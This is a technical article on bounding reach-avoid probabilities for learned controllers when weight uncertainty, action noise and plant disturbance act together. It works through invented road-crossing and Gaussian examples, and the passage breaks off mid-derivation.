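# Reach-avoid bounds when controller randomness and environmental noise act together

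## Where randomness enters a learned control loop

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures the state of a physical system, called the plant, and responds with an action. Thermostats are controllers, and so is the software that keeps a car in its lane. The plant and controller form a closed loop when they run together and each action depends on the current state. In a learned controller, the rule that turns states into actions, called the policy, is usually a neural network. A training algorithm sets the network's weights (its numerical parameters), often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts them to raise a numerical reward.

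Training does not guarantee that the closed loop is safe, so verification tries to establish its safety afterwards. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of a single decision from checks of a whole run. Whole runs need checking because small errors that a policy tolerates at each step can add up over many steps and lead to an unsafe state. When something in the loop is random, verification means quantifying the probability that the system has a desired property (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*). A common property is reach-avoid, which requires the system to enter a goal set, such as a parking bay, without first entering an unsafe set, such as the space that other cars occupy.

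Randomness can enter a learned control loop through the controller's weights, the controller's actions and the plant. Most published methods for bounding the reach-avoid probability deal with only one or two of these sources.

### One step of the loop

Time runs in discrete steps, numbered $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ With all the randomness present, a single step goes as follows.

1. The controller reads the current state $x_k$, for instance a position and a speed.
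2. A random draw sets the network's weights $w_k$.
3. With those weights the network computes a probability distribution over actions, and the controller samples an action $u_k$ from it.
4. A disturbance $v_k$, which the controller did not produce, acts on the plant.
5. The plant moves to its next state, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, v_k)$, where $f$ stands for the plant's dynamics.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) uses the same cycle without sampling weights. Its policy may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, in which case the controller samples from a distribution over actions.

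Drawing new weights at every step is a modelling convention. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) defines its random controllers this way. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a network that models the plant, and notes that the practice is common. If an engineer instead draws the weights once and keeps them, the system is different, because a bad draw lasts for the whole run.

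**Action noise** is the randomness from sampling the action while the weights stay fixed. It comes from a stream of random bits in the controller's computer. *Retriever* (2026), on software for robot manipulation, treats a sampled action as a deterministic function of the policy's input and a separate noise input, so anyone who has logged the noise can replay the run. More data does not remove this randomness, because the designers add it deliberately. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) mentions several reasons for adding it, including exploration during training and coping with an environment the controller can only partly observe.

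An engineer can remove action noise by always taking the most probable action, but this makes a different controller whose risks can differ. A proof about that controller does not cover the policy that samples its actions. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the two versions on an abstraction of the video game Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall while dodging falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0.0 when the policy always took the most probable action and 1.0 when it sampled. This is probably partly because the property had no time limit, so a small recurring chance of collision adds up to near certainty. Their other benchmarks showed no gap. In one, a chicken crossed a busy road with probability 0.7 under either version.

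**Weight uncertainty** is the randomness from drawing the weights from a distribution, as in a Bayesian neural network. Training starts from a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to update it with data, giving a posterior distribution. The randomness reflects ignorance about which weights are right, not anything physical in the vehicle or on the road, so more data should normally shrink it. In practice nobody can compute the exact posterior of a sizeable network, and Wicker and colleagues warn that their results hold only relative to the approximate posterior in use. The uncertain network is the controller in Lechner and colleagues' work, but in Wicker and colleagues' it is a learned model of the plant, so the random draw represents doubt about how the plant will respond to an action.

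**Plant disturbance** is random influence that the controller does not produce, such as wind, ice or a draught through a window. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of heating several rooms, with an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbance added to each room's temperature at every step. More data would improve the estimate of how large these disturbances are but would not reduce them. Applied work separates disturbance from ignorance less clearly. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) counts modelling errors as disturbance, alongside external perturbations, sensor noise and actuator faults, although more data can reduce modelling errors.

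### The reach-avoid probability

Fix a controller, a horizon of $N$ steps, a goal set $G$ and an unsafe set $U$ that does not overlap with it. The reach-avoid probability from a starting state $x$ is the probability of entering $G$ within the horizon without first entering $U$:

$$P_N(x) = \Pr\big[\,\text{for some } k \le N:\; x_k \in G \text{ and } x_j \notin U \text{ for all } j < k \;\big|\; x_0 = x\,\big].$$

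The probability is taken jointly over every random draw in the loop. Events after the first entry into $G$ do not count. A run that stays safe but has not reached $G$ by step $N$ counts as a failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) addresses the infinite-horizon case.

The finite-horizon theory goes back to Abate and colleagues, who treated safety as the optimal control problem of finding a policy that maximises the probability of staying in a safe set. They also showed that this is equivalent to minimising the probability of leaving the set. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) extended the approach to reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states.

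### A vehicle crossing a road

In an invented example small enough to work by hand, a vehicle has to cross a road. At each step the controller goes fast with probability 0.2 and slow otherwise. The road is icy with probability 0.1, independently of earlier steps. A fast attempt gets across if the road is dry and crashes if it is icy. A slow attempt never crashes. It gets across with probability 0.5 whether the road is dry or icy, and otherwise the vehicle stays where it is and tries again at the next step. The far side is the goal set, and a crash is the unsafe state.

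The ice and the even chance in a slow attempt are both plant disturbance. The 0.2 is action noise if it comes from one network with fixed weights. If it is instead an average over many networks whose weights come from a distribution, it also includes weight uncertainty.

A simpler controller that always goes slow never crashes, and its reach-avoid probability over $N$ steps is $1 - 0.5^N$, which is 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two, 0.875 after three and about 0.94 after four. One that always goes fast either crosses or crashes at the first step, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its reach-avoid probability is 0.9 for any horizon. The fast controller therefore has the higher reach-avoid probability for horizons of up to three steps, and the slow one does for longer horizons. The measure treats running out of time and crashing as equally bad, although a crash is worse for passengers. Accounting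 for that difference requires a separate bound on the probability of a crash.

### Which way a bound has to point

In the crossing example, the exact probability is easy to compute. With a neural network and a continuous state space it generally is not, so verification methods return a bound instead. The conclusions we can draw depend on whether it is a lower or an upper bound.

Suppose someone claims that the always-slow controller crosses within three steps with probability at least 0.85. The true probability is 0.875, so the claim is correct. A lower bound of 0.86 proves it. A lower bound of 0.80 is valid but too loose to prove it. An upper bound of 0.90 is also valid, but it cannot prove the claim, because it would also hold for a vehicle that never moved. An upper bound on the reach-avoid probability can only refute a safety claim, by falling below the claimed threshold.

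A safety claim needs a lower bound on the probability of success or an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the property is staying in a safe set, the two are interchangeable, because the probability of staying is one minus the probability of leaving. They are not interchangeable for reach-avoid, which also requires reaching a goal. A vehicle that remains parked has crash probability zero and reach-avoid probability zero, so an upper bound on crashes doesn't show how likely the vehicle is to arrive. Bacci and Parker compute an upper bound on the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which guarantees safety but not arrival at a goal. Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability.

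Much of the newer work also aims at lower bounds. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) takes a given feedback controller and searches for a function of state and time, called a certificate, that guarantees the highest possible lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, see the resulting conservatism as a drawback and train a network to approximate the maximal probability directly. However, the approximation can be too high or too low, and a safety claim requires knowing which.

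### Which sources existing methods cover

Bacci and Parker verify policies that sample from a finite set of actions in a deterministic environment, where the state and action determine the next state. They deliberately leave out randomness in the environment's response and in the controller's perception to focus on the sampled actions, but they say their model could easily include other discrete random elements. Gaussian noise on a continuous state is not discrete. It gives each state infinitely many possible successors, while their model allows only finitely many. In the crossing example, their model as published would include the controller's 0.2 but not the ice.

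In Wicker and colleagues' model, the next state is the output of a Bayesian neural network plus Gaussian noise, so it includes both weight uncertainty and plant disturbance, but the policy is deterministic. Abate and colleagues likewise define a policy as a function from states to inputs. Wicker and colleagues justify their choice by noting that deterministic policies are optimal in their setting. This is a good argument when designing a controller, because if a deterministic policy achieves the highest possible reach-avoid probability, there is no need to consider others. It doesn't help someone who has been given a policy that samples its actions and must say how safe that policy is.

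Gross and Spieker handle sampled actions and a random environment together, but the policy's weights are fixed and their method needs finitely many states and actions. It builds every state that the policy can reach and passes the resulting model to a model checker, a program that computes reach-avoid probabilities on finite models. For a small grid world with two moving obstacles, the model of the sampling policy had 15,625 states and about 892,000 transitions. The computation took 1,325 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds when the policy always took its most probable action.

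Lechner and colleagues put the uncertain weights in the controller, leave the plant deterministic, and ask for certain safety instead of a probability, because 99.9% safety is not enough when millions of vehicles are on the road. Gaussian weights can take any value, so a Bayesian controller will usually have some small chance of an unsafe action. They therefore look for a box of weight values around the mean within which every run is safe for all time, and have the controller reject any draw outside it. This works because the engineer controls the weight distribution and can truncate it. The engineer cannot truncate a disturbance such as wind, so when the plant disturbance is unbounded, a probability bound is often the best possible guarantee.

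Most papers on certificates for noisy plants use a deterministic controller. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), for example, learns certificates and controllers for plants with continuous-time noise, but defines the controller as a function from states to inputs.

| Method | Weights | Actions | Plant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker | fixed | sampled | deterministic | upper bound on failure, finite horizon |
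| Wicker and colleagues | random, in the plant model | deterministic | Gaussian noise | lower bound on reach-avoid, finite horizon |
| Gross and Spieker | fixed | sampled | random, finitely many states | probability from a model checker |
| Lechner and colleagues | random, in the controller | deterministic for given weights | deterministic | certain safety for weights in a box, unlimited horizon |
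| *Training with Hard Constraints* | fixed | deterministic | continuous-time noise | lower bound on reach-avoid |

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe no method that handles random weights, sampled actions and plant disturbance together. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 also found none, though one may exist. Marzari and colleagues list environment uncertainty in the closed loop as an open problem, and note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated by a model.

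Simulation can handle these sources of randomness together by drawing weights, actions and disturbances in every run and counting the successes. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) takes a related approach, estimating the probability that a Bayesian driving controller keeps a simulated car safe over a finite horizon. If 3,000 independent runs from one starting state all succeed, standard statistics give a lower bound of about 0.999 on the reach-avoid probability, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the starting state, or the distribution of starting states, used in the runs. A computed bound of the kind that Wicker and colleagues obtain covers every state in a region and carries no sampling risk, but both methods depend on the accuracy of the plant model.

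## Combining the three sources into one transition kernel

A simulation can sample the weights, actions and disturbances, but a method that computes a bound has to work with their probabilities. It needs the combined kernel, which gives the distribution of the next state from any current state, averaged over all three sources. This kernel is built from the loop's two simpler kernels, one for the policy and one for the plant.

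### Kernels for the policy and the plant

A transition kernel assigns a probability distribution to each starting point. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, uses weather as a toy example. The next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. The kernel consists of these two distributions, one for each kind of day.

The formal definition also requires that, for every set $B$ of outcomes, the probability of $B$ be a measurable function of the starting point, which roughly means that it is regular enough to integrate. Every function on a finite set is measurable, so the condition holds automatically for the weather and for the vehicle crossing the road. It matters when the state is a position or a speed, because the formulas below average over such states.

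The policy is a kernel $\pi(du \mid x)$, the distribution of the action $u$ in state $x$. The plant is a kernel $T(dx' \mid x,u)$, the distribution of the next state $x'$ after action $u$ in state $x$. Here $du$ and $dx'$ are small pieces of the action and state spaces. If the plant follows $x' = f(x,u,v)$, where $v$ is the disturbance, then $T(B \mid x,u)$ is the probability that $f(x,u,v)$ lies in the set $B$.

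### Keeping the action or averaging it out

Multiplying the two kernels gives the joint distribution of the action and the next state, called the product kernel:

$$\pi(du \mid x)\,T(dx' \mid x,u).$$

In the product kernel, the policy first draws an action, and the plant then draws a next state that depends on that action. For the vehicle waiting at the roadside, this kernel gives the first two rows of the table.

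| Action | Far side | Crash | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Either | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The last row adds up the columns and so removes the action. It is the combined kernel, which in general is an integral over actions:

$$K(B \mid x) = \int T(B \mid x,u)\,\pi(du \mid x).$$

With finitely many actions the integral is a sum, which is how Gross and Spieker compute it. The combined kernel contains less information than the product kernel. For example, it gives the total of 0.58 but not the 0.18 of it that comes from fast attempts. This loss does not affect a reach-avoid probability, because the property depends only on states. Checking a requirement on the actions, such as a limit on the number of fast attempts, would need the product kernel.

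The names of these operations vary between authors, so anyone comparing papers has to check the formulas. In Mathlib, the Lean proof assistant's mathematical library, "composition" produces the combined kernel and "composition-product" produces the joint distribution. Marion (2025) notes in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* that the second name is not standard and that other authors often call the same operation a product or a composition.

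Averaging out the action leaves a process that involves states alone. Yüksel (2026), in *Optimization and Control of Stochastic Systems*, proves that if the policy's distribution over actions depends only on the current state (and possibly the time), the states form a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the current state. The proof sums over actions, as in the last row of the table. If the policy also stays the same over time, a single kernel $K$ describes every step. The result does not cover a controller that remembers earlier measurements unless the state includes its memory.

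### Adding the weights

A Bayesian controller has a different policy $\pi_w$ for each weight vector $w$. Write $p(dw)$ for the distribution of the weights and $\mu(dv)$ for the distribution of the plant disturbance. The combined kernel is then a triple integral:

$$K(B \mid x) = \int\!\!\int\!\!\int \mathbf{1}_B\big(f(x,u,v)\big)\;\mu(dv)\;\pi_w(du \mid x)\;p(dw),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B$ equals 1 for states in $B$ and 0 for all others. The innermost integral is the plant kernel $T(B \mid x,u)$. The middle one averages over the actions of a single network, and the outermost one averages over networks.

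The two outer integrals combine into one stochastic policy, $\bar\pi(du \mid x) = \int \pi_w(du \mid x)\,p(dw)$. As long as the controller draws new weights at every step, the loop therefore behaves the same whether the vehicle's 0.2 chance of going fast comes from action noise, weight uncertainty or both. The policy $\bar\pi$ averages the networks' action distributions. A network with averaged weights is a different controller, and the Gaussian example below shows how much the two can differ.

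In the kernel of Wicker and colleagues, $w$ appears inside $T$ because the random weights belong to their plant model. They first average the density of the next state over the weights and integrate the result over the target set. They then reverse the order, taking the probability of landing in the set for each weight vector and averaging those probabilities over the weights. This second form lets them do the calculation in weight space.

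Fubini's theorem justifies the reversal, because it allows an integrable function to be integrated against two fixed probability distributions in either order. The function $\mathbf{1}_B(f(x,u,v))$ lies between 0 and 1, so it is integrable if it is measurable. Neural networks with continuous activation functions are measurable, because their outputs vary continuously with both input and weights.

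The requirement that the distributions be fixed is more restrictive. The distribution $\mu(dv)$ does not depend on $w$ or $u$, so its integral can move to any position. Writing it as $\mu(dv)$ assumes that the plant disturbance is independent of the controller's draws. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) makes the same assumption when it writes the expected cost of a randomised policy as a double integral over separate distributions for the action and the disturbance.

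The action integral cannot move outside the weight integral unless $p(dw)$ also changes, because $\pi_w$ depends on $w$. Suppose half of the weight draws give a network that makes the vehicle go fast with probability 0.1, and the other half give one that does so with probability 0.3. Given that the vehicle goes fast, the second kind of network is three times as likely as the first. Averaging over actions last therefore requires replacing $p(dw)$ with the distribution of the weights given the action.

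### The policy as a function of independent noise

A change of variables removes this dependence. The controller can draw a number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the state and the weights, and then compute its action as $u = g(x,w,r)$. For the vehicle at the roadside, $g$ returns "fast" when $r$ is below 0.2 and "slow" otherwise. The robot software Retriever, which replays runs from logged noise, uses the same idea.

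When the action is a single number, the function $g$ has an explicit form. Let $F(u \mid x,w)$ be the probability that the action is at most $u$, and set

$$g(x,w,r) = \min\{u : F(u \mid x,w) \ge r\}.$$

Then $g(x,w,r) \le u$ exactly when $r \le F(u \mid x,w)$, which happens with probability $F(u \mid x,w)$, so the computed action has the right distribution. An appendix to *Network Compression* (2013) uses this construction and extends it to vectors by induction. If the action is a steering angle and a throttle setting, one uniform number determines the steering angle, and a second determines the throttle from its distribution given that angle.

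*Generalized Engression Models* (2026) states a more general form of this result, called noise outsourcing. For any two random quantities $X$ and $Y$ with values in standard Borel spaces, which include finite sets and vectors of real numbers, there is a measurable function $g$ and a noise variable $\varepsilon$, independent of $X$, such that $(X, g(X,\varepsilon))$ has the same joint distribution as $(X,Y)$. The noise can be Gaussian or uniform.

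The plant can also be described by either a kernel or an equation with independent noise. Yüksel shows that any plant whose next-state distribution depends only on the current state and action can be written as $x' = f(x,u,v)$, with a fresh, independent $v$ at each step. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) define their systems both ways in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, first with the kernel and then with the equation. They define policies as distributions over actions, but then consider only deterministic ones for practical reasons.

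Substituting $g$ into the plant turns the closed loop into one system with one noise vector:

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k,\xi_k) = f\big(x_k,\,g(x_k,w_k,r_k),\,v_k\big), \qquad \xi_k = (w_k,r_k,v_k).$$

Here $F$ is a deterministic function and $\xi_k$ has the same distribution in every state and at every step. The weights, the uniform number and the disturbance are independent, so the order of the three integrals does not matter. The kernel is $K(B \mid x) = \Pr[F(x,\xi) \in B]$. In principle, a method built for a deterministic controller and a noisy plant can therefore handle a stochastic policy too, by treating $\xi$ as the noise.

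In practice, the method's other assumptions may not hold. *Generalized Engression Models* notes that the function $g$ need not be continuous, and the vehicle's $g$ jumps at $r = 0.2$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, assume continuous dynamics and a closed, bounded set of disturbances. If we add $r$ to the disturbance, a policy with two actions breaks the continuity assumption. A Gaussian policy also causes problems, because $g$ is unbounded as $r$ approaches 0 or 1.

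*Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (2024) includes a lemma that reverses the construction, using extra randomness to recover a suitable uniform number from an action that has already occurred. If a log contains only the vehicle's actions, an analyst can draw $r$ uniformly from 0 to 0.2 for each fast attempt and from 0.2 to 1 for each slow one. The recovered number is uniform and independent of the state, but the lemma does not make it independent of the ice.

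### A Gaussian example

In a second invented example, the state $x$ is a number, say a vehicle's distance from a target point. The controller has a single weight $w$ and tries to cut the distance by about half at each step:

$$x' = x + u + v, \qquad u = wx + e,$$

$$w \sim \mathcal N(-0.5,\,0.1^2), \quad e \sim \mathcal N(0,\,0.3^2), \quad v \sim \mathcal N(0,\,0.4^2).$$

$\mathcal N(m,s^2)$ is the Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The draws $w$ (weight uncertainty), $e$ (action noise) and $v$ (plant disturbance) are independent.

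Substituting the action into the plant gives $x' = (1+w)x + e + v$. For a given $x$ this is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian too. Its mean is $0.5x$, and its variance is the sum of $0.01x^2$ from the weight, 0.09 from the action noise and 0.16 from the plant. The combined kernel is therefore

$$K(\cdot \mid x) = \mathcal N\big(0.5x,\; 0.01x^2 + 0.25\big).$$

The product kernel also retains the action, which has mean $-0.5x$ and variance $0.01x^2 + 0.09$. Given the action, the next state has mean $x+u$ and variance 0.16. At $x = 2$, the action and the next state have a correlation of about 0.67, which the combined kernel does not include.

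Weight uncertainty has no effect at $x = 0$, where the controller multiplies its weight by zero. At $x = 5$ it accounts for half of the variance of $x'$, and its effect on rare events is much larger. The probability that the vehicle ends the step farther away than it started, with $x' > 5$, is about 0.0002 under the combined kernel. Fixing the weight at its mean of $-0.5$ reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.25 and the probability to about 0.0000003. A verifier who replaced the Bayesian controller with its average network would understate this risk by a factor of about 700.

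In the enlarged-noise form, with independent standard Gaussian numbers $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the loop is

$$x' = 0.5x + 0.1x\,z_1 + 0.3\,z_2 + 0.4\,z_3.$$

The update can also be written with a single number $z$, as $x' = 0.5x + \sqrt{0.01x^2 + 0.25}\;z$. Both equations have the same kernel and therefore the same reach-avoid probability for any goal and unsafe sets. The longer equation keeps the sources separate, which is useful for a method that treats them differently.

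### From one step to a whole run

A reach-avoid probability concerns whole runs, so the one-step kernels have to produce a distribution over sequences of states. For a run of $N$ steps from $x_0$, that distribution is a product:

$$K(dx_1 \mid x_0)\,K(dx_2 \mid x_1)\cdots K(dx_N \mid x_{N-1}).$$

Chen and colleagues use this fact for kernels that may change from step to step, and prove that the resulting distribution over runs exists. A run without a time limit has no last factor, so constructing its distribution requires the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. As Marion states it, any sequence of kernels, each giving the distribution of the next state from the history so far, determines exactly one distribution over infinite runs whose first $N$ steps agree with the finite product for every $N$. The state spaces need only be measurable.

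Marion's proof starts with events that depend on only finitely many steps, whose probabilities come from the finite products. To extend these probabilities to all events, one has to show that if a shrinking sequence of such events has no run in common, their probabilities fall to zero. Suppose instead that the probabilities all stay above some positive number $\varepsilon$. Since they are averages over the first step, there is some first state $x_1$ from which all the remaining probabilities are still at least $\varepsilon$. The same argument from $x_1$ gives a suitable $x_2$, and so on. The resulting run belongs to every event in the sequence, which contradicts the assumption that they have none in common.

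### The exact backward recursion

The run distribution has too many dimensions to use directly, but we can compute the reach-avoid probability one step at a time. Let $G$ be the goal set and $S$ the set of safe states outside $G$. Chen and colleagues write the reach-avoid probability as the expected value of a sum with one term per step. The term for step $j$ is 1 if the run is in $G$ at step $j$ and was in $S$ at every earlier step, and 0 otherwise. At most one term can be 1, because a run can first enter the goal at only one step.

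Now let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success for a run that is in state $x$ at step $k$, with $N-k$ steps left. In the goal it is 1, and in an unsafe state it is 0. Anywhere else the run has to take another step, and its chance of success is the average of $V_{k+1}$ over the possible next states. This gives

$$V_N = \mathbf{1}_G, \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\,K(dx' \mid x),$$

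and the reach-avoid probability $P_N(x)$ is $V_0(x)$. Wicker and colleagues prove this by induction over time for their Bayesian plant model. Their argument carries over to the combined kernel, because it uses only the Markov property and does not depend on where the randomness comes from.

At the roadside, $V_N = 0$ because the vehicle has no steps left to cross. With one step left, the value is 0.58. With two, it is $0.58 + 0.40 \times 0.58 = 0.812$, and with three, it is $0.58 + 0.40 \times 0.812 = 0.905$. Without a time limit, the value solves $V = 0.58 + 0.40V$, so it is $0.58/0.60 = 0.967$. The remaining 0.033 is the probability of an eventual crash.

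Over three steps, the sampling controller does better than both constant controllers, which reach 0.875 (always slow) and 0.9 (always fast). A deterministic controller that takes the time into account does better still. If it goes slow twice and then fast on its last attempt, it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.975$. The same recursion finds this plan if we choose the better action at each step instead of averaging over the two.

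The backward recursion also avoids feeding a whole distribution of states into a Bayesian neural network, because it evaluates the kernel at one state at a time. A forward calculation would have to feed in a distribution at every step after the first. In the Gaussian example, the state is Gaussian after one step but not after two, because the variance of the second step depends on where the first one ended. The integral still has no closed form for these networks, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute lower bounds for each.

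### Weights redrawn at each step or kept

The combined kernel averages over $p(dw)$ at every step, so it describes a controller that draws new weights each time, the convention that Wicker and colleagues also follow. If the controller draws its weights once and keeps them, the state alone is no longer a Markov chain, because earlier states carry information about the weights. Adding $w$ to the state as a constant component restores the Markov property. The recursion then runs separately for each $w$, giving values $V_0(x,w)$, and the reach-avoid probability is $\int V_0(x,w)\,p(dw)$, a single average over the initial draw. Methods that divide the state space into regions need a lot of computation to do this, since every weight adds a dimension and even small networks have hundreds of weights.

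The table compares the two conventions for the crossing. In all three cases the overall chance of going fast on the first step is 0.2. The middle column uses a weight draw that makes this chance 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. In the last column, the draw has a 0.2 chance of giving a network that always goes fast, and otherwise gives one that always goes slow.

| Steps allowed | Weights redrawn | Kept, fast with chance 0.1 or 0.3 | Kept, always fast or always slow |
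|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.880 |
| No limit | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.980 |

Keeping the weights lowers the probability of success over a few steps but raises it in the long run, because a vehicle still waiting after its first attempt probably has a cautious network. In the last column it certainly has one, so its second attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.58 for a vehicle that redraws its weights. With unlimited time, the cautious network is an advantage because it never crashes.

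A bound proved under either convention may therefore fail under the other. For example, a proof that the vehicle crosses within three steps with probability at least 0.90 could be correct for a vehicle that redraws its weights but false for one that keeps its first draw.

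## Independence between the controller's noise and the plant's noise

The combined kernel multiplies the controller's probabilities by the plant's. At the roadside, this gives a crash probability of $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ per step. Multiplying is right only if ice is as likely when the vehicle goes fast as when it doesn't. If all the ice fell on the fast steps, the crash probability would be 0.1 per step, but separate measurements of the controller and the road would be the same as if the two were independent.

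### The exact requirement

Given the state and the action taken, the next state must not depend on the controller's random draws. In symbols, for every set $B$ of states,

$$\Pr\big[x_{k+1} \in B \mid x_k = x,\ u_k = u,\ w_k,\ r_k\big] = T(B \mid x,u),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight draw and $r_k$ is the uniform number from which the controller computes its action.

The disturbance may still depend on the action. For example, hard acceleration may make the wheels more likely to slip, so that the disturbance has distribution $\mu(dv \mid x,u)$. The requirement still holds, because the weights and the uniform number affect the slip only through the action. The plant kernel becomes $T(B \mid x,u) = \int \mathbf{1}_B(f(x,u,v))\,\mu(dv \mid x,u)$, and the formula for the combined kernel stays the same. However, we can no longer swap the order of the disturbance and action integrals unless we write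 the slip as a function of the state, the action and a fresh uniform number.

For any given controller, some plant kernel makes the formula correct, because a joint probability is always the probability of the action times the probability of the next state given that action. The requirement matters because $T$ usually comes from elsewhere, such as a physical model or test drives with a different controller. Suppose half of the vehicle's fast attempts meet ice and none of its slow ones do. An engineer who measures the road finds ice on one step in ten and calculates a crash probability of 0.02. An engineer who fits the plant kernel to the vehicle's own logs finds that half the fast attempts crash, and correctly calculates $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. But the fitted kernel is wrong for an always-fast controller, which would meet ice on only one step in ten.

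### How the requirement can fail

Shared random seeds can break independence in a simulation. The vehicle goes fast when $r$ is below 0.2. If the simulator starts its own random number generator from the controller's seed, it may draw the same number and make the road icy when that number is below 0.1. The vehicle then goes fast on every icy step. If the simulator instead makes the road icy when the number is above 0.9, the vehicle never goes fast on ice, so it never crashes in simulation, and more runs would not reveal the error.

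**A common physical cause** can also make the controller's noise and the plant's noise dependent. Suppose the network reads a camera image that the verifier's state leaves out. On cold, clear mornings, low sun dazzles the camera and makes the network go fast more often, and the road is also more likely to be icy. Both effects look random in the verifier's model. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) discusses hidden variables that the controller does not observe and the simulator does not model, and notes that the environment then appears to the controller to depend on past events. Adding the hidden cause to the state solves the problem if someone can identify and model it.

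Another agent may react within the step. If a driver responds only to how the vehicle moves, the response depends on the action, and $T$ can include it, though a kernel built from tests on an empty road would omit it. The independence requirement fails if the driver can see more than the action. For example, the vehicle might broadcast its planned speed for the next few seconds, and two weight draws that give the same action now might give different plans.

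### The cost in the crossing example

Let $q$ be the probability that the vehicle goes fast on an icy road at a given step. The separate probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 limit $q$ but do not determine it. The probability that two events both occur cannot exceed the probability of either one, and the probability that at least one occurs cannot exceed 1. For events with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the probability of both therefore lies between $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and $\min(a,b)$, which are called the Fréchet bounds. Here they allow any $q$ from 0 to 0.1.

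The vehicle crosses with probability $0.6 - q$, crashes with probability $q$ and waits with probability 0.4. Without a time limit, its reach-avoid probability is therefore $(0.6-q)/0.6 = 1 - q/0.6$.

| Ice and speed | $q$ | Within three steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0 | 0.936 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.02 | 0.905 | 0.967 |
| Ice only on fast attempts | 0.1 | 0.780 | 0.833 |

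The two faulty simulators produce the first and last rows. If we know only the separate probabilities, the highest probability of crossing we can guarantee, with no time limit, is 0.833. If we assumed independence, we would conclude that the vehicle crosses within three steps with probability at least 0.85, which is false in the last row.

The table covers the case where the even chance in a slow attempt is independent of the controller's choice. If that chance can depend on the choice, then in the worst case slow attempts succeed with probability 0.3 per step instead of 0.4, and the limiting reach-avoid probability falls to $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

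### The cost in the Gaussian example

In the Gaussian example, the action noise $e$ has standard deviation 0.3 and the plant disturbance $v$ has standard deviation 0.4. If their correlation is $\rho$ and they are jointly Gaussian, their sum has variance $0.09 + 0.16 + 0.24\rho$. The standard deviation of the sum is 0.5 if they are independent, 0.7 if they are perfectly correlated, and 0.1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated, because they then mostly cancel.

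From $x = 2$, the next state has mean 1, and the weight uncertainty adds 0.04 to its variance. The next state satisfies $|x'| \le 2$ with probability 0.968 if $e$ and $v$ are independent and 0.915 if they are perfectly correlated.

Other forms of dependence can be worse than perfect correlation, because two Gaussian variables need not be jointly Gaussian. We can get a bound that holds for any dependence between the controller's draws and the disturbance by splitting the overshoot between them. The state passes 2 only if the controller's total error, $0.2z_1 + 0.3z_2$, exceeds 0.49 or the disturbance exceeds 0.51. These events have probabilities of about 0.087 and 0.101, and the probability of passing $-2$ is about 0.0001 or less. The probability of staying between $-2$ and 2 is therefore at least 0.81.

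### An allowance for small dependence

When the dependence is weak, we can subtract an allowance from the bound for the independent case. Let $K$ be the assumed kernel and $\tilde K$ the true one. Suppose that, from every safe state outside the goal, their total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon$, meaning that the probabilities they give any set of next states differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

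For a function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, the average of $h$ is the integral over $t$ from 0 to 1 of the probability that $h > t$. Each of these probabilities differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two kernels, so the averages do too. Now let $V_k$ and $\tilde V_k$ be the values from the backward recursion with each kernel. In any safe state outside the goal,

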